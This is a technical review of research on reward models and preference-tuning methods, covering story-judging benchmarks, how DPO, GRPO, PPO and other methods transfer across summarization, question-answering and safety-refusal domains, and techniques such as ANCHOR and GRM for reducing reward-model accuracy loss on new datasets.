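*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a third benchmark, StoryRMB. Each of its 1,133 items has a premise and four stories, and the judge must pick the story labelled best, so guessing scores 25%. The stories average about 3,000 words, much longer than LitBench's.

| Judge | Accuracy on StoryRMB (%) |
|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 14.9 |
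| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 18.7 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 21.3 |
| WQRM | 24.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 32.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after story training | 24.3, 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, before and after story training | 53.5, 75.0 |

Several general reward models did no better than guessing, and three did clearly worse. WQRM was also at chance, even though its developers had trained it on text edits specifically to judge writing, so training on some kind of writing is evidently not enough for this task.

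The scores below 25% probably come from a preference for machine-written prose. In 509 items, the story labelled best is by a person and the other three are by language models. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse on these items than on the 624 where language models wrote all four stories. A judge that guessed at random among the machine-written stories would be right on a quarter of the 624 and none of the 509. Its overall accuracy would be 13.8%, close to the lowest score in the table.

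Much therefore also depends on how the labels were made. For the 509, Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best, asked annotators to confirm it, and dropped 91 cases in which the annotators were unsure. For the other 624, four language models scored the stories. In the 230 cases where the models' rankings disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. In the remaining 394, people checked the models' combined ranking, which stood if they couldn't decide. People therefore ranked the stories from scratch in only a fifth of all items.

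The labels for machine-written stories may partly reflect how language models rate stories. Xia and colleagues tried a separate method in which a language model scores each story. The method picked the labelled winner in 94% of items without a human-written story but only 54% of those with one. GPT-4o's result of 66.3% also warrants caution because GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate stories.

### What training on stories added

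Xia and colleagues then trained two scalar reward models, called StoryReward, on nearly 94,000 pairs of stories. Some pairs were ranked by reader numbers on Douban, a Chinese website. Others paired a human-written story with a version that a language model had altered, for instance by giving it a new ending. About half consisted of two machine-written stories, and a language model judged many of these. Training raised the Qwen model's score from 53.5% to 75.0% and the Llama model's from 24.3% to 61.4%, although the untrained versions were tested as ordinary language models, not as reward models.

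Some of that gain could come from recognising human authors. A judge that always picked the human-written story when there was one, and guessed otherwise, would score 58.7%. StoryReward-Qwen scored higher, so it must have learned something else as well. But sentence lengths varied more sharply in the stories it picked than in the labelled winners, by a measure that rises when very short or very long sentences are common. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may treat this variation, which is typical of human writing, as a sign of quality.

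Their first attempt at training on stories used original human stories as the preferred answers and machine-written ones as the rejected answers, and the resulting model scored below 30%. They attribute this to surface differences between the two kinds of text, which let the model separate them without judging the stories. Yet a model that reliably preferred human writing would have scored almost 59% on the benchmark, so this one had apparently learned cues that were specific to its training pairs and did not identify human writing in the test.

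The researchers had language models write both texts in each pair to make them more alike. One model was given the human author's continuation of the story and the other was not, and the researchers treated the first model's version as the preferred one.

The best evidence for StoryReward comes from a test in which Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 new stories for each of about 100 premises and people ranked them. When Xia and colleagues compared StoryReward's choice with another reward model's, people had ranked StoryReward's choice lower in fewer than 30% of cases. Because a language model wrote every story, StoryReward could not succeed by recognising human authors. This is stronger evidence of transfer than LitBench's 56.4%, though the two studies measured success differently and StoryReward's training had included many machine-written stories.

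### Why the benchmarks disagree about reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* presents written reasoning as the likely reason for its best result, while in *LitBench* reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first claim depends on a single model that scored much lower in a later study. Ying and colleagues also compared models that differed in base model and training data as well as in whether they reasoned.

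LitBench's comparison is better controlled, because the judges with and without reasoning learned from the same story pairs. But it tested only one way of teaching a model to reason, which was to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 judged the stories itself, it agreed with Reddit's readers only 70% of the time, and judges trained on its explanations may also learn its preferences and end up close to its accuracy. The reasoning judges also improved with size, reaching 74%, while those that gave only a verdict did not, so the gap might shrink with larger models.

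RM-R1 models learn differently. According to Li and colleagues, judges of this kind are trained largely on whether their final verdict is correct. The model can then find its own reasoning that works, but with only two possible verdicts it can also be right for bad reasons. When Li and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts and a valid format, accuracy on LitBench barely changed, from 67.0% to 66.7% with Gemma and from 62.8% to 63.3% with a smaller Qwen model. When they also rewarded reasoning that covered the kinds of points human critics make, accuracy rose to 69.6% and 65.7%, so the content of a judge's reasoning seems to matter more than whether it writes any.

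The labels may also favour different methods. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators worked from a written guide to originality, structure and style, so a judge that reasons through similar criteria could plausibly reproduce their scores. LitBench's labels combine the votes of readers who did not have to give reasons. If a story won because its last line made people laugh, a judge that carefully compares imagery and coherence could choose the wrong story. In LitBench, judges' explanations that discussed the plot tended to accompany correct verdicts, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

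*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, gives some further support to scalar models. A leading scalar model was slightly more accurate on writing than on reasoning tasks, while a generative one was less accurate on writing, possibly because the length of the texts interfered with its judgments.

### A test that could settle it

The simplest decisive experiment would train several judges from the same base model on the same story preference pairs, varying only how they reach a verdict. One would output a score, another would imitate a stronger model's explanations, as in LitBench, and a third would write its own reasoning and be rewarded for correct verdicts. The experiment would then repeat the training with general feedback in place of stories. If reasoning helped only the judges trained on general feedback, its role would be to apply known standards to an unfamiliar genre. If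 it helped neither group, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's original score would need another explanation.

All the judges would have to evaluate the same texts, some written by people and some by language models, with verdicts from both trained annotators and ordinary readers. That would separate the effects of author and audience, which changed together in LitBench's human test. The preferred text should be the longer one in half the pairs, each pair should appear in both orders, and new readers should judge a sample to show how much agreement is possible.

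The test would also need many more pairs per genre than WritingPreferenceBench has. If two judges disagree on 30% of poetry pairs and one is truly five percentage points more accurate, researchers would need about 940 poetry pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

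## Training a model in one domain and testing it in another

The story benchmarks test judges, but a policy can transfer even when its reward model does not, so policies need to be tested separately. Researchers can also train a policy in one domain with several methods and test its writing in another to see whether the method affects how much transfers.

### Fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned it on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then tried two ways of adding a reward model. In best-of-16, the fine-tuned model writes sixteen summaries and the reward model picks one. In RLHF, they used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against the same reward model. Best-of-16 is useful for diagnosis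 because it uses the reward model without changing the fine-tuned model.

GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, on Reddit posts and then on news articles. Best-of-16 did best in both domains, followed by RLHF and then plain fine-tuning. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model's pairwise accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and that drop may not mean the model got worse, because people also agree less about the news pairs. Kirk and colleagues concluded that best-of-16 did worse on news because the fine-tuned model did. If the reward model had failed on news too, best-of-16 would have lost more than plain fine-tuning did.

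They also tested models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. On new instructions fairly similar to the training data, the three methods had similar generalization gaps. On requests with several steps that built on one another, RLHF generalized much better than the others. This suggests that its advantage grows as the test data differ more from the training data, though the evidence comes from one difficult test set. RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which may help when a request has several parts.

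RLHF made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues had each summarization model write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, then counted distinct word sequences and compared the summaries' embeddings. By both measures, the RLHF model's summaries of the same text were much more alike than the fine-tuned model's. Its summaries of different texts were also more alike, but the difference was smaller. Best-of-16 did not reduce variety between texts by these measures, so using a reward model can't fully explain the loss. A stronger KL penalty should have kept the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model, but it lowered both quality and variety. Kirk and colleagues suggested that supervised fine-tuning might be better for story generation.

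### Five preference methods on two models

In January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues extended the comparison to five preference methods and two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Three of the methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) are offline, so they train the model on a fixed set of answers. KTO uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an added penalty on rejected answers.

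PPO and GRPO are online, so a reward model scores new answers as the policy writes them. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers in a GRPO group score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, and training makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. A reward model that scored every summary of a news article two points too high would not affect training, because only differences within the group count. But scores of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6 would give the same advantages as the original four, so GRPO can amplify small, meaningless differences between scores in an unfamiliar domain.

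GPT-5-nano judged the first two shifts, from Reddit to news summaries and from engineering to cooking questions. A later version adds a third shift, in safety training, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods over-specialise. After training on Reddit, Llama's gap between Reddit and news was 31.78 points with DPO but only 3.79 with GRPO. Their explanation is that every step of offline training strengthens whatever separates the preferred Reddit answers from the rejected ones, including quirks of Reddit. In online training, the answers change along with the policy, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. Deng, Bai and colleagues, in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, also describe distribution shift as a challenge for DPO. They say the usual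 remedy is to generate fresh answers from the policy, which is resource-intensive.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. DPO's loss comes from the same penalized objective as RLHF, so it also discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting point. The online methods' reward model learned from the same Reddit pairs, so its scores can pass quirks of the Reddit data on to the policy.

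### How much of the gain reached news summaries

After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, Llama's win rates were 59.57% on Reddit and 36.07% on news. The table shows how each method changed these rates, because untuned Llama already had a gap of 29.01 points.

| Method | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Change on Reddit | Change on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | +30.30 | +22.02 |
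| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | +21.49 | +15.03 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | +1.39 | −0.77 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | +3.00 | +22.71 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.27 | +23.62 |

KTO retained about 70% of its gain, close to DPO's 73%. ORPO had a gap of 25.66 points, which Karouzos and colleagues count as further evidence of over-specialisation. But the fine-tuned model already had a gap of 23.50, and ORPO hardly changed either score.

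DPO, GRPO and PPO scored within 1.6 points of one another on news, so someone who needed only news summaries would have little reason to prefer any of them. The gap between Reddit and news is much smaller for GRPO than for DPO, mainly because GRPO scored 27 points lower on Reddit. DPO's advantage on Reddit can fairly be called specialised because it brought no matching benefit on news, though it did no visible harm there either.

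Win rates are also an uneven scale, because a policy that already wins 90% of comparisons can gain at most 10 points, however much better its answers become. The Bradley–Terry formula corrects for this by converting a win rate p to a score difference of log(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, DPO gained 1.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on news, so it retained 50% of its gain rather than 73%. The correction is approximate because each win rate is an average over many prompts, and the reference summaries in the two domains differ in quality.

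### A different pattern with OLMo

OLMo began with almost no gap, at 41.78% on Reddit and 39.14% on news. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, DPO raised its news win rate by 2.66 points but lowered its Reddit win rate by 2.35, so there was no Reddit gain that could carry over to news. DPO and GRPO produced much larger gains when fine-tuning had included human-written news summaries, although the preference pairs still came only from Reddit. The next table shows their gains over the fine-tuned model in those cases.

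| Fine-tuning data | Method | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news | Retained, in points | Retained, on the score scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and news | DPO | 46.28 | 26.50 | 57% | 47% |
| Reddit and news | GRPO | 30.95 | 15.47 | 50% | 48% |
| News only | DPO | 51.42 | 22.16 | 43% | 33% |
| News only | GRPO | 28.47 | 13.90 | 49% | 48% |

After fine-tuning on both kinds of summary, DPO retained more than GRPO in percentage points and about the same on the score scale. After fine-tuning on news alone, GRPO retained more on both measures. DPO had the higher news win rate both times, at 66.90% to GRPO's 55.87% after fine-tuning on both kinds and 60.40% to 52.14% after news alone. Llama's best news result from Reddit preferences also came from DPO, at 68.50% after fine-tuning on both kinds, compared with GRPO's best of 63.09%.

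Training on the same Reddit pairs lowered OLMo's Reddit score after fine-tuning on Reddit but raised it by 51 points after fine-tuning on news. The reason is unclear, though the training settings may be partly responsible. The main text lists DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as 10⁻⁶, while the appendix lists it as 10⁻⁵. The appendix also lists a learning rate for KTO that is about a twelfth of DPO's. Some of the apparent differences between methods may therefore come from how much each run changed the model.

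### What fine-tuning contributed

Adding human-written news summaries to the fine-tuning data raised Llama's news win rate from 36.07% to 57.31% before any preference training. This 21-point gain is about as large as the gain from training on Reddit preferences with DPO, GRPO or PPO. A model may therefore do badly on news largely because it hasn't learned the form of a news summary, which examples can teach without preference comparisons.

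The order of training also made a large difference. Llama's win rate on news was 56.40% when it was trained on news summaries first and Reddit summaries second, but only 35.22% in the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that learning the target domain's style first provides a stable foundation. The 35.22% is still surprising, because fine-tuning on news alone gave 54.90%.

DPO's gains similarly depended on the fine-tuning that came before it. DPO added less than two points in each domain after fine-tuning on news alone, but 24.65 points on Reddit and 9.16 on news after fine-tuning on news and then Reddit. The researchers conclude that how a model is adapted to the target domain matters more than which preference method is used, and their summarization results mostly support this.

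### Engineering advice for cooks

On the question forums, preference training added almost nothing that could transfer. After supervised fine-tuning on engineering answers, Llama won 60.74% of comparisons on engineering and 60.08% on cooking. After further training with DPO, it won 60.73% and 61.45%. The untuned model had already won 61.37% on cooking. Karouzos and colleagues nonetheless infer that standards of helpfulness transfer readily, because generalization gaps were close to zero with every method.

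For OLMo, fine-tuning on engineering answers raised the cooking win rate from 57.34% to 64.35%, and preference training with DPO then lowered it to 57.53%. The gap after DPO was only 2.72 points, even though DPO had cancelled nearly all of fine-tuning's gain in cooking.

The judge may also have missed differences in style. One user asked why recipes put chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey. The answer from Llama trained with DPO on engineering answers was that the vegetables stop the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. Karouzos and colleagues regard this as an engineering-style answer to a cooking question. It was still relevant, since the user had guessed that the vegetables might stop the fat from smoking. The answer from Llama fine-tuned on both forums was about stock and gravy instead.

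To test the judge, the researchers gave it a second set of instructions that asked for "a professional culinary persona", ordinary kitchen terms and no engineering jargon. The table shows Llama's win rates on cooking questions under both sets of instructions.

| Training | Standard judge | Culinary judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on engineering | 60.08 | 57.06 | −3.02 |
| The same, then DPO on engineering | 61.45 | 57.62 | −3.83 |
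| Fine-tuning on cooking | 64.94 | 61.45 | −3.49 |
| The same, then DPO on engineering | 64.69 | 61.92 | −2.77 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's cooking answers | 76.04 | 77.60 | +1.56 |
| The same, then DPO on pairs made with those answers | 75.52 | 79.00 | +3.48 |

Karouzos and colleagues take the losses in the first two rows as evidence that the standard judge overlooked engineering habits. But the model that learned only from the cooking forum lost just as much. The forum's users presumably don't all write like professional chefs, so the culinary judge may have penalised informal writing as well as engineering habits. The larger model's polished answers suited that judge's instructions better than the forum's own answers did.

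### Refusing harmful requests

In the safety experiment, the models learned from about 12,300 pairs about cybercrime, and the researchers scored their answers with OpenAI's moderation model, with higher scores meaning safer answers. Untuned Llama scored 38.40 on cybercrime and 32.90 on violence, and untuned OLMo scored 35.94 and 48.22. After supervised fine-tuning on cybercrime, scores on violence were only 39–42. Karouzos and colleagues take this to confirm that refusing one kind of request does not transfer to the other.

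Their other results suggest that refusal can transfer between domains, provided the model first learns to refuse. GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs scored only 43.90 on cybercrime itself, so there was little to transfer. When the researchers applied KTO directly to untuned OLMo, its score rose by 38.58 points on cybercrime and 28.27 on violence, so the gain on violence was 73% as large. With DPO, the gains were 19.26 and 9.90 points, or 51% as large on violence.

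Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, tested similar methods on an older 7-billion-parameter Llama. They started with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, then trained it on preferences about instructions and safety. The table shows what percentage of the time each version gave harmful information when asked for it. The source requests resemble the safety training data, while BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are separate collections.

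| Method | Source requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

DPO transferred about as well as PPO here, and much better than KTO or ORPO, although those two are offline methods like DPO. The DPO-trained model rejected at most about 2% of harmless requests, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. KTO did better than DPO on safety in the OLMo experiment but worse in this one, so any general ranking of the methods is doubtful.

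Best-of-16 did badly on DataAdvisor, where it could choose only from the answers of a model that complied with 91.3% of harmful requests. If the sixteen answers had been independent, at least one would have been safe for about 77% of requests, but best-of-16 returned a safe answer for only 26%. Either the fine-tuned model kept failing on the same requests, or the reward model did not score the safe answers highest.

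DPO and KTO also did well on factuality. On new instructions, the share of answers at least as accurate and complete as the reference fell by 10.3 points with DPO, 12.8 with KTO and 18.8 with PPO. But DPO's answers were often long, which may make them look more complete to a judge. Janiak and colleagues used a separate program to detect unsupported claims in summaries of Reddit posts, which were new to these models, and DPO and KTO again did well.

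### The same method can help one model and harm another

Work on mathematics also suggests that the training method alone doesn't determine transfer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The reward came from checking the answers, not from human preferences. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

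The researchers compared the approaches Qwen took to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach found in none of the original model's sixteen responses to that question.

Cheng and colleagues treat training as changing how often a model uses different approaches. Approaches that worked on the training problems become more common, which helps on a new task if they work there too. If the new task needs an approach that has become rare, performance falls. Preference tuning may work similarly. Learning to put the main point first could help with both Reddit and news, while learning to write in the poster's voice would help only with Reddit.

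*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of feedback examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. A new genre may depend on features that were rare or absent in the source domain, and in that case more source data would not necessarily help.

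### Preference pairs made by a larger model

A developer may have plenty of prompts in a new domain but no feedback. Karouzos and colleagues tried to fill this gap with pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model supplies the training data. Llama-3.3-70B answered prompts from the target domain, and the researchers treated each of its answers as preferred and the dataset's existing answer as rejected.

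Fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries brought Llama-3.1-8B to a news win rate of 83.37%, well above any result from Reddit preferences. Adding DPO on the teacher-made pairs lowered it to 78.50%. The main benefit therefore came from imitating the teacher's summaries, and the comparisons added nothing. PPO did worst with this data, at 61.42% on news. (The January version gives its Reddit win rate as 71.87% in a table and 31.87% in the text.)

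Fine-tuning on a tenth of this data, about 29,000 articles, was enough to reach 83.68%. KTO and ORPO also did slightly better on news with the smaller set, while DPO lost 1.4 points.

These models might have improved because the teacher writes well or because it summarized news articles. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had the same teacher summarize Reddit posts.

| Training data and method | Reddit win rate | News win rate |
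|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data, fine-tuning | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries, fine-tuning | 72.41 | 44.15 |
| Teacher's news summaries, fine-tuning | 95.70 | 83.37 |
| Original Reddit data, DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries, DPO | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| Teacher's news summaries, DPO | 95.79 | 78.50 |

The teacher's Reddit summaries helped a little on news, while its news summaries helped a lot. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from using data from the target domain.

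The Reddit win rates suggest that a matching domain was not the main advantage. Fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries produced a Reddit win rate of 95.70%, compared with 72.41% for fine-tuning on its Reddit summaries. Something about the news data evidently helped in both domains. The amount of data can't explain this, because fine-tuning on a tenth of the news set still gave a Reddit win rate of 92.75%.

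One possibility is that the model learned to write longer summaries from the news texts, which averaged 760 tokens, compared with 310 for Reddit. In all three news examples the study gives, the model trained with the teacher's news data wrote the longest summary. Its summary of an article about the Greek island of Kefalonia has 100 words, compared with 35 for the model trained on the original Reddit preferences and 50 for the human-written reference. The judge's instructions called for concise summaries, but the judge may still have preferred fuller ones.

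GPT-5-nano, which judged the trained models, also preferred the teacher's answer to the original in 96.5% of 200 news pairs. A model that learned to imitate the teacher was therefore likely to win with this judge. People might have agreed with GPT-5-nano's choices, but the researchers compared them with human choices only on the question forums.

In the safety experiment, the teacher's instructions told it to decline harmful requests firmly and suggest safe alternatives. Llama trained on the resulting data scored above 99 on cybercrime and above 95 on violence with every method except PPO. This approach works well when developers already know what they want and can describe it to a capable model, but the scores do not show that people's preferences about cybercrime carried over to violence. Fine-tuning OLMo on the teacher's answers gave scores of 99.78 and 95.64, but DPO then reduced them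 to 74.52 and 63.14. KTO and ORPO kept OLMo above 95.

### Less varied writing

Training on the teacher's data also made a model's summaries of the same article nearly identical. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of sixteen summaries as one minus the average similarity of their embeddings, so a score of zero would mean that all sixteen had the same embedding. The table gives the scores for Llama on news articles.

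| Method | Trained on original Reddit data | Trained on the teacher's news data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The researchers' conclusion that online methods preserve variety holds for the teacher's data but not for the Reddit data. With the Reddit data, PPO, an online method, produced the least varied summaries of all, while KTO, an offline method, lost little variety.

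Losing some variety can be an improvement, since sixteen accurate summaries of one article ought to cover much the same facts. Llama fine-tuned on human-written news summaries scored only 0.30 for variety, compared with 0.46 for the version fine-tuned on Reddit, but it won far more comparisons on news.

Summaries of unrelated articles that follow the same pattern are harder to defend. After DPO on the teacher's data, Llama opened its summaries of articles about food trends, Kefalonia and football refereeing with "The article discusses". It then reported what "the author" described or advised, and what the article recommended or suggested. After DPO on the Reddit data, Llama used a different tone for each subject.

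About 10% of the summaries from the teacher-trained model contained this pattern, compared with 0.2% of the human-written references and of the summaries from Reddit-trained models. The teacher used it in 10.5% of its summaries, so the smaller model had copied it at almost the same rate. A judge that compares one pair of summaries at a time can't detect this repetition, because each summary is fluent and sensible by itself. So win rates in poetry or advertising could stay high even if every piece came to sound the same.

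### Comparing methods at equal source scores

Karouzos and colleagues tested each shift in only one direction. Joke preferences carried over much better from paid assessors to Reddit than from Reddit to the assessors, so training on news and testing on Reddit could give different results. The study did not adjust its win rates for length, although the 2023 experiments with a length-only reward showed how much length can affect them. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer differently.

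A fairer comparison would start every method from the same fine-tuned model and the same preference pairs, save the policy at many points during training, and compare policies with equal win rates in the source domain. After GRPO, Llama had a win rate of 62.57% on Reddit and 58.78% on news. Under DPO, it presumably passed 62.57% on Reddit on the way to 89.87%. If it transferred 73% of its gain throughout training, its news win rate was then about 38%, and GRPO transferred far more for the same progress on Reddit. If its news win rate had already reached 58%, DPO first learned preferences common to both domains and then those specific to Reddit. In that case, stopping DPO early would have given much the same result as GRPO.

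The experiment should also include a version of DPO in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of answers and the reward model labels them. If this version transferred as well as GRPO but ordinary DPO did not, GRPO's advantage would come from training on fresh answers. If both versions of DPO transferred less well than GRPO, the cause would more likely be the DPO loss. Researchers would need to run each method several times and in both directions, and have people compare summaries of equal length.

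## Why reward models lose accuracy on a new dataset

A reward model trained on one preference dataset usually predicts another dataset's labels less accurately than a model trained on that other dataset would. If the training method causes this gap, better methods should reduce it. But the labels in the two datasets may also reflect different preferences, in which case no method that learns preferences only from the first dataset can close the gap completely.

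Le and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B after training on each dataset's own labels.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 67.8 (Anthropic Helpful), 71.3 (UltraFeedback) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 61.0 (HelpSteer3), 64.7 (UltraFeedback) |
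| UltraFeedback | 77.3 | 73.5 (HelpSteer3), 71.5 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 64.9 (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2 (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3 | 92.6 (Anthropic Harmless), 96.5 (RAIL) |
| RAIL | 91.1 | 90.2 (Anthropic Harmless), 81.2 (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

Over these twelve transfers and the same twelve with Qwen3-8B, models trained on other datasets scored on average 5.2 points lower than models trained on the target dataset. The gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness, largely because models trained on other datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the one trained on it. The reason is unclear, though PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels may be noisier than its test labels. A model trained on the target dataset is therefore a useful reference, but not always an upper limit.

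An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found larger losses. The team trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models separately on Chatbot Arena votes, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. On each dataset, the models trained on the other two scored about 10 percentage points lower on average than the model trained on that dataset. The losses varied widely. The UltraFeedback model predicted Arena votes as well as the Arena model did (74.4% against 74.1%), but on HH-RLHF it scored 12 points lower than the HH-RLHF model.

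### The drift explanation

One proposed cause is representation drift. For each prompt and answer, a language model computes a hidden representation h, a list of thousands of numbers that encodes what the model has picked up about the text. The last layer of a reward model has weights u and turns h into a score:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Training can raise a preferred answer's score by changing u or by moving h in the direction of u. The weights in u usually start out random, so the first steps push h in an arbitrary direction. Later steps strengthen whatever features separate preferred from rejected answers in the source data. The loss doesn't penalize the model for losing other features. For example, a pretrained model may represent whether a poem's metre is regular, but training on pairs of answers about software could make that information less accessible without increasing the loss.

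If this explanation is right, a model that stays closer to its pretrained state should lose less accuracy on other datasets, and should benefit less on the source dataset. Drift from that state isn't always harmful, because the largest *WorldPM* model kept improving on several kinds of test as it trained on millions of forum pairs.

### Penalising drift

Le and colleagues tested the idea in May 2026 using weak-to-strong generalization, a setting that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model learned from half of a dataset's labels, then labelled the other half for a larger model, the student, which never saw the original labels. The pairs were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

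Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and penalises the distance between the two models' representations of both answers:

loss = preference loss + λ ( D(A) + D(B) )

D(y) = average over the tokens of y of ‖h − h_ref‖² / d

Here h and h_ref are the trained and frozen models' final-layer representations of the same token, and d is how many numbers each contains. The researchers set λ to 0.0001. If training changed every number by 10, the penalty would be 0.02, while the preference loss starts at 0.69, so the trained model can still change a lot.

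The study measures the student's gain over the small model on the source dataset (raw gain) and on a target dataset (out-of-distribution gain). Its net transfer score is the gain on the target minus any loss on the source. One competing method, SEAM, has the pretrained student write reasons based on general principles before the small model chooses a label. With Llama, and HelpSteer3 as the source, SEAM beat the small model by 9.95 points on the target, Anthropic Helpful, but trailed it by 15.67 points on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score was −5.72.

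ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with SEAM and two other methods. That count overstates its performance somewhat, because its out-of-distribution gain and net transfer score were identical in every case, so many of its wins are counted twice. ANCHOR had the best accuracy in 11 of the 24 transfers, and SEAM had the best in 7. ANCHOR was also more accurate than ordinary training on the small model's labels in 17 of the 24.

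ANCHOR failed most clearly when Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. It scored 56.8%, below both ordinary training and the small model that had supplied the labels, which each scored 59.4%. Changing the penalty's strength or applying it to middle layers did not help. Even training on the original HelpSteer3 labels gave only 58.4%. SEAM reached 67.6%, not far below the 71.3% of a model trained on Anthropic Helpful. Qwen evidently had knowledge useful for judging these answers, but training on HelpSteer3's preferences did not teach it to use that knowledge.

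### Does drift cause the loss?

Several results fit the drift explanation. ANCHOR generally kept the student's representations closer to the pretrained ones. Le and colleagues also froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear scoring layer to each, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. The layer fitted to ANCHOR's representations was more accurate than the one fitted to those from ordinary training, by 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 points on UltraFeedback. Other ways of restraining training, including stopping early and penalising changes to the network's weights, also helped the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, and the weight penalty beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback.

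The average gains are harder to reconcile with the idea that ANCHOR mainly protects general features. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 0.92 points on target datasets and 1.12 on source datasets, whereas protecting general features should have helped more on the targets. ANCHOR may simply have stopped students from copying the small model's mistakes, which would help on both. Nearly half of the total improvement on targets came from Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the setting in which the researchers had chosen λ. Without that student, the average target gain is 0.56 points.

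Stronger penalties kept the student's representations closer to the pretrained model's but gave lower accuracy, so some drift seems to be useful.

Ordinary students were 6.37 points behind models trained on the target dataset's labels, and ANCHOR reduced this gap to 5.45. Models trained on the source dataset's original labels were 5.22 points behind. ANCHOR therefore removed most of the extra loss caused by the small model's labels but did little to reduce the loss from changing datasets. Drift could still contribute to that loss, because models trained on the original labels can drift too. The study applied ANCHOR's penalty only to students trained on machine-made labels, so its results don't show whether the penalty would reduce the remaining 5.22 points.

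### Keeping the ability to write

A method from 2024 gives better support for the explanation. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the layer that a language model uses to predict the next word and added the scoring layer beside it. Both layers read the same hidden representation, which therefore has to remain useful for writing:

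loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss

The version that worked best lowers the text loss by making the preferred answer more likely. The researchers called the result a generalizable reward model (GRM). They trained it on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, and tested it on that collection and two others.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
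|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Pretrained network frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
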